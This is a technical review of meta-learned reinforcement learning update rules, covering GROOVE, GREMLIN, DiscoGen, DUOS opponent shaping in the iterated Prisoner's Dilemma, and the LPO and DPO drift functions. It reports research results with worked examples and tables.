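Random grid worlds are less useful because few of them pose a difficult problem. A maze that puts an object many steps from the start forces an agent to explore, but randomly placed walls seldom form such a maze. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Its upper bound on the error grows with the mismatch between training and target environments, and extra training tasks may not help unless enough of them are relevant to the target.

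### Algorithmic regret

Jackson and colleagues then looked for a way to find useful grid worlds automatically. Their system, GROOVE, is based on regret, the difference between the best achievable result and the actual one. For an environment φ and a rule η,

regret = V(best rule for φ) − V(η)

where V is the expected return of an agent at the end of its lifetime in φ. The first term is usually impossible to compute, so GROOVE replaces it with the result of a hand-designed algorithm, A2C:

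algorithmic regret = V(A2C) − V(η)

Suppose an A2C agent ends with a return of 0.9 and an agent trained by the rule ends with 0.3. The algorithmic regret is 0.6, so the environment contains something the rule could learn to handle. The regret is zero if both agents reach 0.9, or if walls cut off every object and both agents score nothing. A system that selected environments only for low scores would keep choosing impossible ones like the latter.

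GROOVE stores up to 4,000 grid worlds with high regret. Whenever an agent finishes its lifetime, GROOVE calculates the regret and updates the store. The next agent has a 50% chance of training in a stored grid world, and otherwise gets a new random one. Jackson and colleagues selected from randomly generated grid worlds rather than training a network to design them, because each measurement of regret takes a whole lifetime.

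In unseen grid worlds, rules discovered on randomly selected training environments fell short of 75% of A2C's return almost three times as often as GROOVE's rules. The two kinds of rule did about equally well on the half of the grid worlds where each scored highest. On Atari, GROOVE's rules had the higher average score on 39 games and the others on 17, with a tie on Montezuma's Revenge. On four ProcGen games, which Jackson and colleagues chose because A2C could learn them, GROOVE's rules did better on two, worse on one and the same on one. Neither kind of rule came close to the best hand-designed algorithms available for Atari in 2023.

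GROOVE produced worse rules when it compared agents with a stronger baseline than A2C. In grid worlds, researchers can calculate the optimal policy and how far an agent falls short of it. Selecting training grid worlds by that shortfall produced rules that performed worse on all four MinAtar games. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this measure favours artificially difficult grid worlds, because an optimal policy needs no time to learn. Using PPO in place of A2C also gave lower scores. LPG's architecture can represent A2C but not PPO, so comparing against PPO may select problems that LPG can't learn to solve.

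Measuring regret against A2C also has a drawback. If A2C and the rule both fail in a grid world, the regret is zero, even if a better rule would succeed there. GROOVE's selection therefore helps a rule match A2C but does little to help it surpass A2C.

### Sixteen games made from random networks

Gaspard tested whether discovery needs human-designed environments at all. A GREMLIN game consists of random neural networks that nobody trains. Its state is a list of 32 numbers between −1 and 1, the agent has four actions, and every episode lasts 128 steps. One network takes the state s and the action, and proposes a new state u. The game then moves part of the way towards it:

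s′ = (1 − α)s + αu

Each game has its own α, between 1/16 and 1. With α = 0.25, a number moves a quarter of the way to its proposed value, so 0.4 with a proposed value of −0.8 becomes 0.1. About a quarter of the games also add random noise.

Two more networks determine the reward. One of them, the anchor, prefers a single action in each state. The other, f, gives the next state a score between −1 and 1. The reward is

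r = ½f(s′) − ½ if the agent's action differs from the anchor's

r = ½f(s′) if the two actions are the same

If the agent follows the anchor into a state with a score of 0.2, it receives 0.1. If it chooses differently and reaches a state with a score of 0.6, it receives −0.2. The second choice could still be better in the long run if it leads to more high-scoring states, so following the anchor is not necessarily the best strategy.

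An agent may learn little from a random game, for instance if one action is nearly always right. Gaspard rejected any anchor that chose the same action in more than 75% of sampled starting states. Gaspard then trained two agents on each candidate game for 65,536 steps each, using Double DQN, a close variant of DQN. A game passed if both agents reliably beat the best constant action and the best repeating sequence of actions.

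From the first 48 games that passed, Gaspard chose 16 for discovery:

- the eight in which Double DQN had the largest advantage over these simple strategies
- four in which both Double DQN agents also beat the anchor's strategy
- four at random from the rest

GREMLIN screens its environments once, before discovery, whereas GROOVE adapts them as the rule improves. Discovery then followed DiscoRL's procedure for 224.8 million steps and took about 616 GPU-hours. Of those steps, 43.0 million served only to assess agents for the outer loop.

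#### Results on generated and human-designed games

Gaspard scored the generated games on a scale where random play is 0 and DQN is 1. Agents that learned from the untrained rule averaged about 0 on the training games. Agents that learned from the discovered rule averaged 0.97, 0.98 and 0.88 on the three groups of training games, and 0.96 on four other games that had passed the screen but were not used in discovery. DQN scored higher than the discovered rule on all 16 training games and on three of the four others. Disco103 had not trained on any of the 16 training games, but the discovered rule beat it on only nine of them.

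Gaspard also used six human-designed tasks. In the four Atari games, agents received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images. The table shows average returns for five agents after 4 million steps each.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| Lunar Lander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
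| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

GREMLIN's rule trailed DQN on all six tasks and Disco103 on five. Disco103 itself beat DQN only on Qbert and Seaquest.

On human-designed games, GREMLIN's rule closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN, depending on the game. On the four unseen games from the generator used in training, it closed about 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The rule therefore transferred well to new generated games, but much less well to human-designed ones.

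Generated games give informative rewards at every step and always end after 128 steps. In Acrobot, by contrast, the agent has to swing a jointed arm back and forth to build up momentum, and it loses a point per step until it reaches the goal. An Acrobot episode can last 500 steps, and an Atari episode can last 27,000 decisions. After 500,000 training steps, GREMLIN's agents almost never reached the goal in Acrobot, but four of the five had learned to by 4 million steps.

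More varied training environments might help a discovered rule generalise. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that memory-based agents generalised better with more environments or more reward functions, but only a diverse mixture of both closed the gap between training and test performance. GREMLIN's games vary in both respects, but all share the same two-part reward and episode length. Gaspard proposes comparing a fixed set of games with a constant supply of new ones, using the same number of discovery steps.

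### What one discovery run can support

GREMLIN's rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games, which is strong evidence that this discovery run improved it. If discovery had made no difference and each game were an independent coin toss, the rule would have had about a 1 in 67 million chance of winning all 26.

However, all of these agents learned from the same discovered rule. Testing more agents would show how consistently that rule works, but not how often discovery would produce a rule as good. Researchers usually run discovery only once because it takes so much compute, as Goldie and colleagues note in their comparison of discovery methods. Jackson and colleagues' Atari results are stronger in this respect because they cover five rules discovered with GROOVE and five discovered with random selection.

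The comparisons between rules are limited because Gaspard trained only two agents per method on each generated game and five on each human-designed task. In Space Invaders, three of GREMLIN's agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule's average. GREMLIN's lead over Disco103 on Breakout is small compared with the differences between agents, and so is Disco103's lead over DQN on Seaquest. Disco103's lead on Qbert is much larger, but its agents' scores also varied widely.

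The Double DQN screen makes the comparison with DQN less fair. Double DQN and DQN used the same network, optimiser and exploration schedule, so a game that suits one is likely to suit the other. The screen would have removed any game that only a very different algorithm could learn. DQN's lead on the generated games may therefore come partly from how Gaspard selected them. The screen doesn't explain DQN's lead on the six human-designed tasks, which Gaspard did not select this way.

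### Keeping the test tasks hidden

A discovered algorithm can look general because its designers tested it on the same problems they used to develop it. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, which was built to prevent this. It generates algorithm-discovery problems in 14 areas of machine learning. Each problem has separate datasets or environments for discovery and for the final test. For example, one reinforcement learning problem uses the MinAtar versions of Breakout and Freeway for discovery, and Asterix and Space Invaders for testing. DiscoGen creates the test files only after discovery has ended.

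The DiscoGen experiments used language-model agents that write algorithms as code, so they are only indirect evidence about meta-gradients, but they show that an algorithm's ranking can change on unseen problems. In one experiment, three open-weight models from 2025 each wrote one component of a learning algorithm, such as its loss function. Each model generated attempts until it had three working versions for each problem.

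The table gives Elo ratings, calculated from pairwise comparisons. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time.

| Algorithm | Discovery datasets | Hidden test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard human-written code | 1080 | 1153 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1049 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 986 | 954 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 885 | 894 |

On the discovery datasets, the standard code led DeepSeek's algorithms by 31 points, which implies that it would win about 54% of comparisons. On the test datasets, it led by 155 points, which implies about 71%. Its lead over the other two models also grew. These larger leads show that some of the apparent progress was specific to the discovery datasets, though newer models would probably have higher ratings.

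Goldie, Wang and colleagues also examined two algorithms that had transferred especially well. Neither was the best on its discovery datasets, and the algorithms that were best there generally transferred poorly. Choosing a rule by its discovery score can therefore miss one that generalises better. Oh and colleagues chose among versions of LPG by testing them on two Atari games, but those games could then no longer be used as unseen tests.

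Another experiment varied the number of discovery problems. A second language model rewrote the discovery agent's instructions 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different problems. Goldie, Wang and colleagues then compared the four final sets of instructions on other problems:

| Problems used to improve the instructions | Rating on discovery datasets | Rating on hidden test datasets | Rating on hidden test datasets, new areas of machine learning |
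|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

The first two columns of ratings cover areas of machine learning that supplied problems for rewriting the instructions, and the last covers four areas that did not. Using more problems led to better results on the hidden datasets, but there was no such trend on the discovery datasets. The gain was smaller in the new areas, where the 95% intervals for 1 and 30 problems overlap. The instructions based on a single problem were mostly advice about Breakout.

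### New agents, longer lifetimes and new reward scales

Rules like LPG can train agents with different architectures, but a rule can evidently fail to teach even a game from its own discovery set when the agent and the length of training change. Disco103's discovery set included all four Atari games in Gaspard's tests, but Gaspard's agents were much smaller, received memory bytes instead of images and trained for a much shorter time. On Breakout, they averaged 1.55, hardly better than the 1.42 of agents using GREMLIN's untrained rule. The learning rate may have been part of the problem, since Gaspard used the same one for every learned rule and every task.

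A rule can fail when agents train with it for longer than its discovery runs lasted, as when the evolved policy loss made agents collapse. GREMLIN's rule held up better, since agents could train with it for 4 million steps although the longest lifetimes during its discovery were 1 million. On the four training games where Double DQN had beaten the anchor, their average score rose from 0.74 after 500,000 steps to 0.98 at the end. Some of that improvement may have come within the first million steps, but the agents did not lose it afterwards.

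A rule can also remain stable over a long lifetime while the agent stops improving. In a grid world with frequent rewards, agents trained with Jackson and colleagues' time-aware version of LPG kept improving after those trained with ordinary LPG had levelled off. Their time-aware version of Learned Policy Optimisation also worked in lifetimes of 50 million steps, although they had discovered it with lifetimes of 10 million.

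Luo's audit provides the clearest evidence on reward scale. Without persistent state, Disco103 lost much of its tolerance for small rewards on Catch. Luo changed only the size of the rewards, so the results don't depend on differences between games. GREMLIN has not been tested this way. Its training rewards always lay between −1 and 0.5. Some of the human-designed tasks have much larger rewards, but they differ from the generated games in too many other ways to show whether reward size was a problem. Multiplying the rewards in one of the generated games would test this directly.

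## A discovered rule that learned to steer other learners

Unlike a game such as Breakout, which stays the same however an agent learns to play it, another learner adjusts to what the agent does. The agent can therefore act in ways that change what the other learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Lee and colleagues discovered an update rule for repeated games against other learners, called DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). The agents it trains shape their opponents, although the researchers did not write shaping into the outer objective.

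### The Prisoner's Dilemma between learners

The main test is the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 for each | 0 for the agent, 5 for the opponent |
| Agent defects | 5 for the agent, 0 for the opponent | 1 for each |

In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, players can respond to each other's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, for instance, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, so a player who defects against it gains 5 once and then faces defection in the next round.

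A naive learner treats its opponent's current policy as fixed and changes its own policy to raise its own return. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that two naive learners usually end up defecting. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2, and pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. Their own method, LOLA, looks one update ahead. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters, a LOLA agent increases

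V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where V₁ is the agent's return and Δθ₂ is the next update of a naive opponent. That update depends on θ₁, so the agent can differentiate through it and adjust θ₁ partly for its effect on the opponent. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, extended the horizon to 100 updates with M-FOS, a network that picks a new policy for every episode. With the same payoffs, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its opponent, a naive learner, averaged −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner mostly cooperated, then alternated between defecting and a policy that still gave the learner some reason to cooperate.

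LOLA needs the opponent's payoffs and learning rule, and M-FOS observes the opponent's policy in games like this one. DUOS uses only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in its own matches.

### From match statistics to a new policy

A match lasts 20 rounds, and a lifetime is a series of matches. The agent's policy depends only on the previous round, so it has to cover five situations: the first round and the four possible combinations of previous moves. After each match, the rule receives for every situation:

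- a code that identifies it
- the share of rounds spent in it
- an estimate of how often the opponent cooperated there
- the agent's own probability of cooperating there
- the agent's average reward there

A recurrent network combines these with the agent's payoff table and carries a memory from match to match. For each situation, the rule then outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the agent adds to its log-odds of cooperating:

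log-odds = ln[p/(1 − p)]

If the probability p is 0.5, the log-odds are 0, and an output close to 1 raises p to about 0.73. From p = 0.9, an output close to −1 lowers p to about 0.77. Going from 0.9 to 0.1 takes at least five matches. The agent then fits a small policy network to the new log-odds. Unlike Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL, DUOS has no value estimates or unlabelled predictions.

### Credit for the rest of the lifetime

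The outer loop maximises a weighted sum over a lifetime of 100 matches:

E[w₀V₀ + w₁V₁ + … + w₁₀₀V₁₀₀]

V_k is the agent's expected payoff per round after k updates, with later rounds discounted. The weights w_k favour fast learning because each of the first few policies counts about 16 times as much as each one from the second half of the lifetime.

Lee and colleagues used the likelihood-ratio estimate from the background section, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3. A noisy output ỹ after match k contributes

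(G − b) × ∇log p(ỹ)

where G is the weighted sum of all later values in that lifetime and b is the average of the same sum in the three comparison lifetimes. Suppose that the rule outputs 0.2 for one situation and the noise turns this into 0.5. The derivative of log p(ỹ) with respect to the output is then (0.5 − 0.2)/0.3² = 3.33. If the rest of the lifetime goes better than the baseline, so that G − b is 0.3, the product is 1, and the outer loop adjusts the rule towards a higher output in similar circumstances.

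This estimate has no five-update window, so if cooperating more lowers the agent's reward now but raises it 20 matches later, the later gain counts in full. But the estimate is noisy, and each training step used 128 lifetimes for every type of opponent. At first, 40% of the training weight went to games between two copies of DUOS and 40% to games against naive learners. The rest went to opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

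### How a changing policy produced cooperation

New agents trained with the frozen rule then played 50 matches against a naive learner that learned faster than any used during discovery. Both players began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4%. The DUOS agent earned 4.39 per round in the last match. These figures imply that the naive learner earned about 0.56 per round, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1.

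To test whether the agent's final policy was enough to cause this, Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with the same naive learners, but had the agent use its match-50 policy, unchanged, from the first match.

| | Policy changes | Final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| Agent's reward per round, last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| Agent's reward per round, whole lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
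| Naive learner's reward per round, whole lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The final policy gives the learner little reason to cooperate. Against an agent that cooperates in 16.4% of rounds, a learner that always cooperates earns at most 3 × 0.164, or about 0.49 per round, so it does better by defecting. The agent's earlier policies must have made cooperation more attractive. Tit-for-tat, for example, would do this because cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by at most 2 in the current round and raises it by at least 3 in the next. Once the learner has learned to cooperate, it needs time to unlearn this, and the agent can defect in the meantime.

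The control rules out only one fixed policy. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier method, the Good Shepherd, that shapes learners with a policy that never changes. A fixed policy can also extort, by cooperating just often enough that the opponent still does slightly better by cooperating. With these payoffs, extortion could earn almost 4.33 per round from an opponent that has fully adapted. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a more demanding comparison, the "deception bonus", which is how much more the best deceptive strategy earns than the best fixed one. The DUOS experiment does not measure this. However, a fixed policy could hardly explain why the learner was still earning 0.56 after 50 matches, since adapting to any fixed policy would eventually have earned it at least 1. Lu and colleagues made the same argument about the naive learner's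 score against M-FOS.

Success also depends on how the opponent learns. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (*Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, 2019) studied no-regret learners, which in the long run do about as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. They proved that if such a learner has two actions, no opponent can earn more from it in the long run than by committing to one strategy in advance and letting the learner respond. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a learner would almost always defect, and the DUOS agent could earn only about 1 per round. The naive learner was easier to exploit because it followed the gradient of its return against the opponent's current policy.

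DUOS also came first in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against eight other methods, earning an average of 2.18 per round, ahead of a version of LOLA at 1.96. Much of its lead came from playing the naive learner, without which DUOS would have led by 1.93 to 1.83. It earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, which is compatible with its objective, because the outer loop maximised the agent's own return, not its margin of victory.

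### Cooperation between copies

When both players learned with DUOS, they cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over their lifetime and in 99.8% of the final rounds. Players using rules from different discovery runs also learned to cooperate with each other. The rule receives no label identifying its opponent, so only what happens in the matches can lead it to treat naive learners differently.

The outer objective had directly encouraged this cooperation. In games between copies, it credited both with their average payoff. If both cooperate, the average is 3. If one switches to defecting, its own payoff rises to 5 but the average falls to 2.5, so the outer objective doesn't reward defecting against a cooperating copy. Lee and colleagues justify this scoring by noting that a change to a shared rule affects both copies, so in a symmetric game the average payoff validly measures what one copy can expect.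 That makes sense for a rule that will often meet itself, but the result isn't evidence that separate, self-interested agents would learn to cooperate.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides such evidence from memory-based agents, like those of RL², that each maximised only their own return. The agents learned to cooperate when they played half of their training episodes against random fixed strategies and half against another learning agent. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting.

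Weis and colleagues traced the cause in stages. Playing against varied strategies taught the agents to adapt within an episode. A new agent trained against one of these adaptable agents learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation. The naive learners in DUOS's training may have created similar pressure, but the shared credit makes it impossible to tell how much.

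### Other games and harder opponents

Lee and colleagues also used the rule from the Prisoner's Dilemma, without further training, in two other games with two actions. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each earns 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 4. DUOS came third of seven methods. Its agents kept crashing into M-FOS and another shaping method, SHAPER, which had both learned to drive straight on. The DUOS agents earned about 0.1 per round against each, when swerving would have earned them 1.

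A rule discovered on Chicken itself did yield. In a tournament without SHAPER, it raised the score from 1.81 to 2.11 but fell from first place to third, because yielding helped its rivals even more. It was also much easier to exploit.

In Stag Hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts a stag alone earns nothing, while one who hunts a hare earns 3. The transferred DUOS rule came fifth of seven with 3.42 per round, 0.25 behind the winner. A rule discovered on Stag Hunt scored 0.25 more than the transferred one in the tournament without SHAPER. The transferred rule was therefore useful in both games but not as good as one made for them. Its payoff table stayed the same throughout discovery, so it could not learn how to adjust its updates to different payoffs. The transfer was also smaller than Learned Policy Gradient's from grid worlds to Atari, since the number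 of actions, the policy network and the match length did not change.

To make the rule harder to exploit, Lee and colleagues added six rounds of training against new opponents. In each round, they froze the rule and trained an exploiter to maximise its own return against it, then trained the rule further against a mixture that included the exploiters. An exploiter could see the agent's current policy before choosing its own.

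This clearly helped in Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A fresh exploiter's advantage over a standard reference strategy fell from 0.376 to 0.144. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, and the interval for the change included zero. The exploiters may not account for all of the improvement, because the final rule also trained for 2,000 steps instead of 800 and against a wider range of naive learners and fixed strategies.

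The Coin Game was the hardest test for shaping. Two agents move around a small grid and earn 1 for each coin they collect, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2. The grid has too many states for separate log-odds changes. The rule instead outputs a multiplier m between −1 and 1, which depends on the type of coin each player last collected, and the agent follows

sum over steps of m × (advantage) × ∇log π(a|s)

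With m = 1, the rule is REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. The discovered multipliers were all between 0.99 and 1.00, so the outer loop had rediscovered REINFORCE, not a rule that would steer an opponent. DUOS came third of five.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a multiplier is too limited a form for shaping, but that may be only part of the reason. A variant with the same form, trained only against copies of itself, earned 0.075 per step in self-play, compared with 0.014 for the tournament rule. Multipliers can therefore do more than reproduce REINFORCE, at least when both agents share the credit.

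### Why return was enough

Steering a naive learner raises an agent's lifetime return, so an outer loop that searches for higher returns can discover steering even if nobody specifies it as a goal. M-FOS had already shown this for a network that picks policies, and DUOS shows it for a frozen update rule that trains each new agent from a random policy. Selection for lifetime return is enough to explain the steering, without a separate goal inside the rule. However, people did create the conditions for it by choosing opponents that could be steered and a score that covered many of the opponents' updates.

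The same ability can help or harm the other learner, depending on the payoffs. In one experiment from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs altered so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. It steered a naive language-model agent into cooperating in every run, and the naive agent's reward rose from 1 to 2.86 per step.

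An outer loop can also produce long-term strategies when the inner objective is deliberately short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma against their own previous move. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by 0.5 and raised the next one by 1. With a discount factor of 0, agents trained by ordinary policy gradient defected as intended. They then added an outer loop that regularly replaced the weakest agents with copies of the strongest. Many agents now cooperated, although the reward and the inner discount were unchanged. When the outer loop used a policy gradient instead, agents cooperated only if the outer loop's score covered more than one step. Both outer loops changed the agents' parameters directly, whereas DUOS's outer loop influenced its agents only through the update rule.

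## Discovered rules that can be read as formulas or code

The rules in Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), DiscoRL and DUOS are neural networks, so researchers have to work out what they do by experiment. Other methods produce rules that people can read. Some train a network first and then look for a formula that approximates it. Others have a language model write programs and keep the ones that train the best agents.

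### Mirror learning and the drift function

An agent estimates its advantages from data that its old policy collected, and these estimates become less reliable as the policy moves away from the old one. Many algorithms therefore discourage large changes. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, described a whole family of such algorithms. Each update looks for the policy π that maximises

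E[A(s, a)] − E[D(π|s)]

Here A is the advantage of an action under the old policy, and D is the drift function, a penalty for moving away from that policy. An algorithm can also restrict the search to policies close to the old one. A valid drift function meets two conditions:

- It is never negative, and it is zero if the policy stays the same.
- Its slope is zero at the old policy.

Keeping the old policy scores zero, because its average advantage and its drift are both zero. If a new policy scores at least zero in every state, its average advantage in each state is at least as large as its drift. Drift is never negative, so the average advantage isn't either, and the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

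The condition on the slope ensures that the drift doesn't prevent the agent from improving. Suppose that moving a share x of probability to a better action raises the average advantage by 0.4x. With a drift of x², the best move is x = 0.2, for a net gain of 0.04. With a drift of x, whose slope at zero is 1, the drift would exceed the gain in advantage for every move, so the agent would never improve.

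Kuba and colleagues proved that, for every algorithm in the family, the return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best possible value. The proof assumes exact advantages and an exact search for the best policy, but real agents use sampled estimates and a few gradient steps. The guarantee is the same for every valid drift function, including one that is always zero, so it can't show which trains agents fastest.

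PPO belongs to this family. It depends on the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities. In PPO's usual form, a good action earns no further credit once ρ exceeds 1.2, and a bad action earns none once ρ falls below 0.8. The corresponding drift is the average of

max(0, [ρ − clip(ρ)] × A)

where clip(ρ) is ρ limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. With A = 1 and ρ = 1.5, the drift is 0.3. Subtracting it from ρA = 1.5 leaves 1.2, the same as at ρ = 1.2, so the agent has no reason to go further.

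### From a network to a formula

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) used an outer loop to learn the drift function. The resulting rule is called Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), and Jackson and colleagues later added information about time to it. A small network computes the drift from eight functions of ρ and A, such as (1 − ρ)A and (log ρ)². All eight are zero when ρ = 1, and the network has no constant terms, so its output there is also zero. A final step subtracts one millionth from the output and replaces any negative result with zero, which makes the drift flat around ρ = 1, as the condition on the slope requires.

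The outer loop used evolution strategies to maximise the agent's return at the end of training. The network started close to PPO's drift function. Lu and colleagues trained it only on Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot. A version that started from scratch also learned to stop rewarding large changes, but only for bad actions, and it performed much worse.

Because the rule depends only on ρ and A, Lu and colleagues could plot it as a two-dimensional map of how strongly it pushes each action's probability up or down. They noticed two features that recurred in rules trained on different tasks:

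- When an action looks bad and its probability has already fallen a long way, LPO pushes the probability back up. PPO merely stops pushing it down.
- When an action looks good, LPO keeps raising its probability beyond PPO's limit, but with less and less force. It largely ignores extreme advantages, which may come from errors in the critic.

Lu and colleagues turned these features into a formula with no network, called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

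drift = max(0, (ρ − 1)A − 2 tanh[(ρ − 1)A/2]) if A ≥ 0

drift = max(0, A log ρ − 0.6 tanh[(A log ρ)/0.6]) if A < 0

tanh(x) is close to x near zero and levels off at 1 or −1, so the drift is negligible for small changes and grows for larger ones. Differentiating ρA minus the drift gives how strongly the rule raises or lowers an action's probability. Positive numbers in the table mean that the rule raises it.

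| Advantage A | Ratio ρ | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.20 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

For an action with an advantage of −1, DPO's update switches from lowering the action's probability to raising it when the probability ratio falls below about 0.56. For an advantage of −2, the switch happens at about 0.70, so a worse-looking action needs a smaller drop in probability before the update reverses. Nobody can calculate such a threshold for DiscoRL by hand.

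Lu and colleagues tested LPO and DPO on eight tasks in Brax, a robot simulator, with ten runs each. Both beat PPO on most tasks, and DPO did about as well as LPO. Both also worked on MinAtar games, although the outer loop had trained LPO only on Ant. All three algorithms used settings chosen for PPO, which if anything favoured PPO. The results are from 2022, and PPO was the only baseline. Lu and colleagues also warn that LPO may have adapted to details of Brax's speed-optimised version of PPO.

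Lu and colleagues also used the formula to test their interpretation of the LPO network. They discarded the network and trained agents with only the features they had identified, which is a more direct test than the regression on LPG's predictions. The network's map also had sharp spikes near ρ = 1, but adding these to the formula did not improve performance. DPO matched LPO without them, so the two main features are probably enough to explain LPO's advantage over PPO, though the test does not show how much each contributes.

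On Ant, policies trained with LPO or DPO also stayed more random than those trained with PPO, without an entropy bonus. This follows from the two features, which both stop the agent from concentrating too much probability on a few actions.

### Five ways to produce a rule

DPO required people to study the network and write the formula themselves. Goldie and colleagues compared automatic ways of producing rules:

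- **Black-box learning** trains a neural network, by meta-gradients for LPG and by evolution strategies for the other rules.
- **Distillation into a network** trains a new network, either the same size or with layers half as wide, to copy the original's outputs.
- **Symbolic distillation** searches for a formula with the same outputs as the network.
- **Language-model proposal** starts from a hand-designed algorithm. A language model rewrites it as code, sees how well the new version trains agents, and tries again.

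Their overall assessment was as follows. The three kinds of distillation need no further play, but they do need an existing network to copy.

| Method | Play needed | Discovery time | Readability | Suitability for complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | High | Slow | Poor | Best |
| Same-size network copy | None extra | Slow | Poor | Good |
| Smaller network copy | None extra | Medium | Poor | Good |
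| Symbolic distillation | None extra | Medium to slow | Medium | Poor |
| Language-model proposal | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

For LPO, all the distilled versions performed about as well as the original network, and often slightly better in new environments. The language model's rules did worse in the environments used for discovery but best in new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. In one published conversation, the model's first working proposal scored 0.975, compared with 0.970 for PPO, and the next two scored 0.941 and 0.630.

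Most of the other tests involved learned optimisers such as OPEN. The language model did best by a wide margin on a simple optimiser with eight inputs, but failed badly on a version of OPEN without memory, which has many more inputs. It did better when it started from Adam, a standard optimiser, but the best result was almost the same as Adam. Goldie and colleagues could not use a language model for LPG at all, because there is no hand-designed algorithm with unlabelled predictions like LPG's to start from.

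The language model's optimisers also had a learning rate that people tuned for each environment, so part of their success in new environments came from extra trials there. The model was o3-mini, and today's much stronger models might handle more inputs.

#### Why formulas fail with many inputs

Symbolic distillation builds formulas from operations, inputs and constants, changes them at random and keeps those that best fit the network's outputs. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and a formula that uses many inputs has to be long.

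LPO's two underlying variables were few enough for this to work. With eight inputs the search already struggled, and one of the resulting optimisers produced invalid numbers in new environments. For OPEN, the search had to consider 20 inputs and settled on formulas that were almost constant. One of them, with rounded constants, simplifies to

change in weight = −0.00041 − 0.00014 × tanh(exp|m|) × noise

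where m is the logarithm of the average size of recent gradients. The tanh term always lies between 0.76 and 1, so every weight changes by nearly the same amount, plus some noise. The formula ignores the direction of the gradient, so it can't systematically reduce the agent's loss.

Goldie and colleagues did not attempt a formula for LPG because its memory multiplies the number of inputs. With 19 inputs at each of 20 steps, a formula would have 380 variables.

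A formula may lose properties of the network it copies even when it performs well. The formula that Goldie and colleagues obtained for LPO after training on MinAtar performed about as well as the original network, but it breaks a condition of mirror learning. For an advantage of 1, its slope just above ρ = 1 is about 0.57 instead of zero. The formula therefore has no guarantee of improvement.

### Searching over working code

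In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of working algorithms. They started from PPO, DQN and SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns from stored experience and trains two critics. The model could change five components: how the agent encodes observations, the target for its value estimates, the critic's loss, the policy's loss and a bonus for exploration. The search changed one component at a time at first, and later several together.

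Each task had its own search, which tested about 230 programs. Each program first trained one agent for 50,000 steps. About 18 programs went on to longer training with two seeds, and five of these went on to train for a million steps with three seeds. For SAC on simulated robots, testing took about 87 GPU-hours per search, compared with an estimated 1,330 if every program had received the full test. The short first test can eliminate rules that start slowly but end well, much as a short lookahead does in meta-gradient methods.

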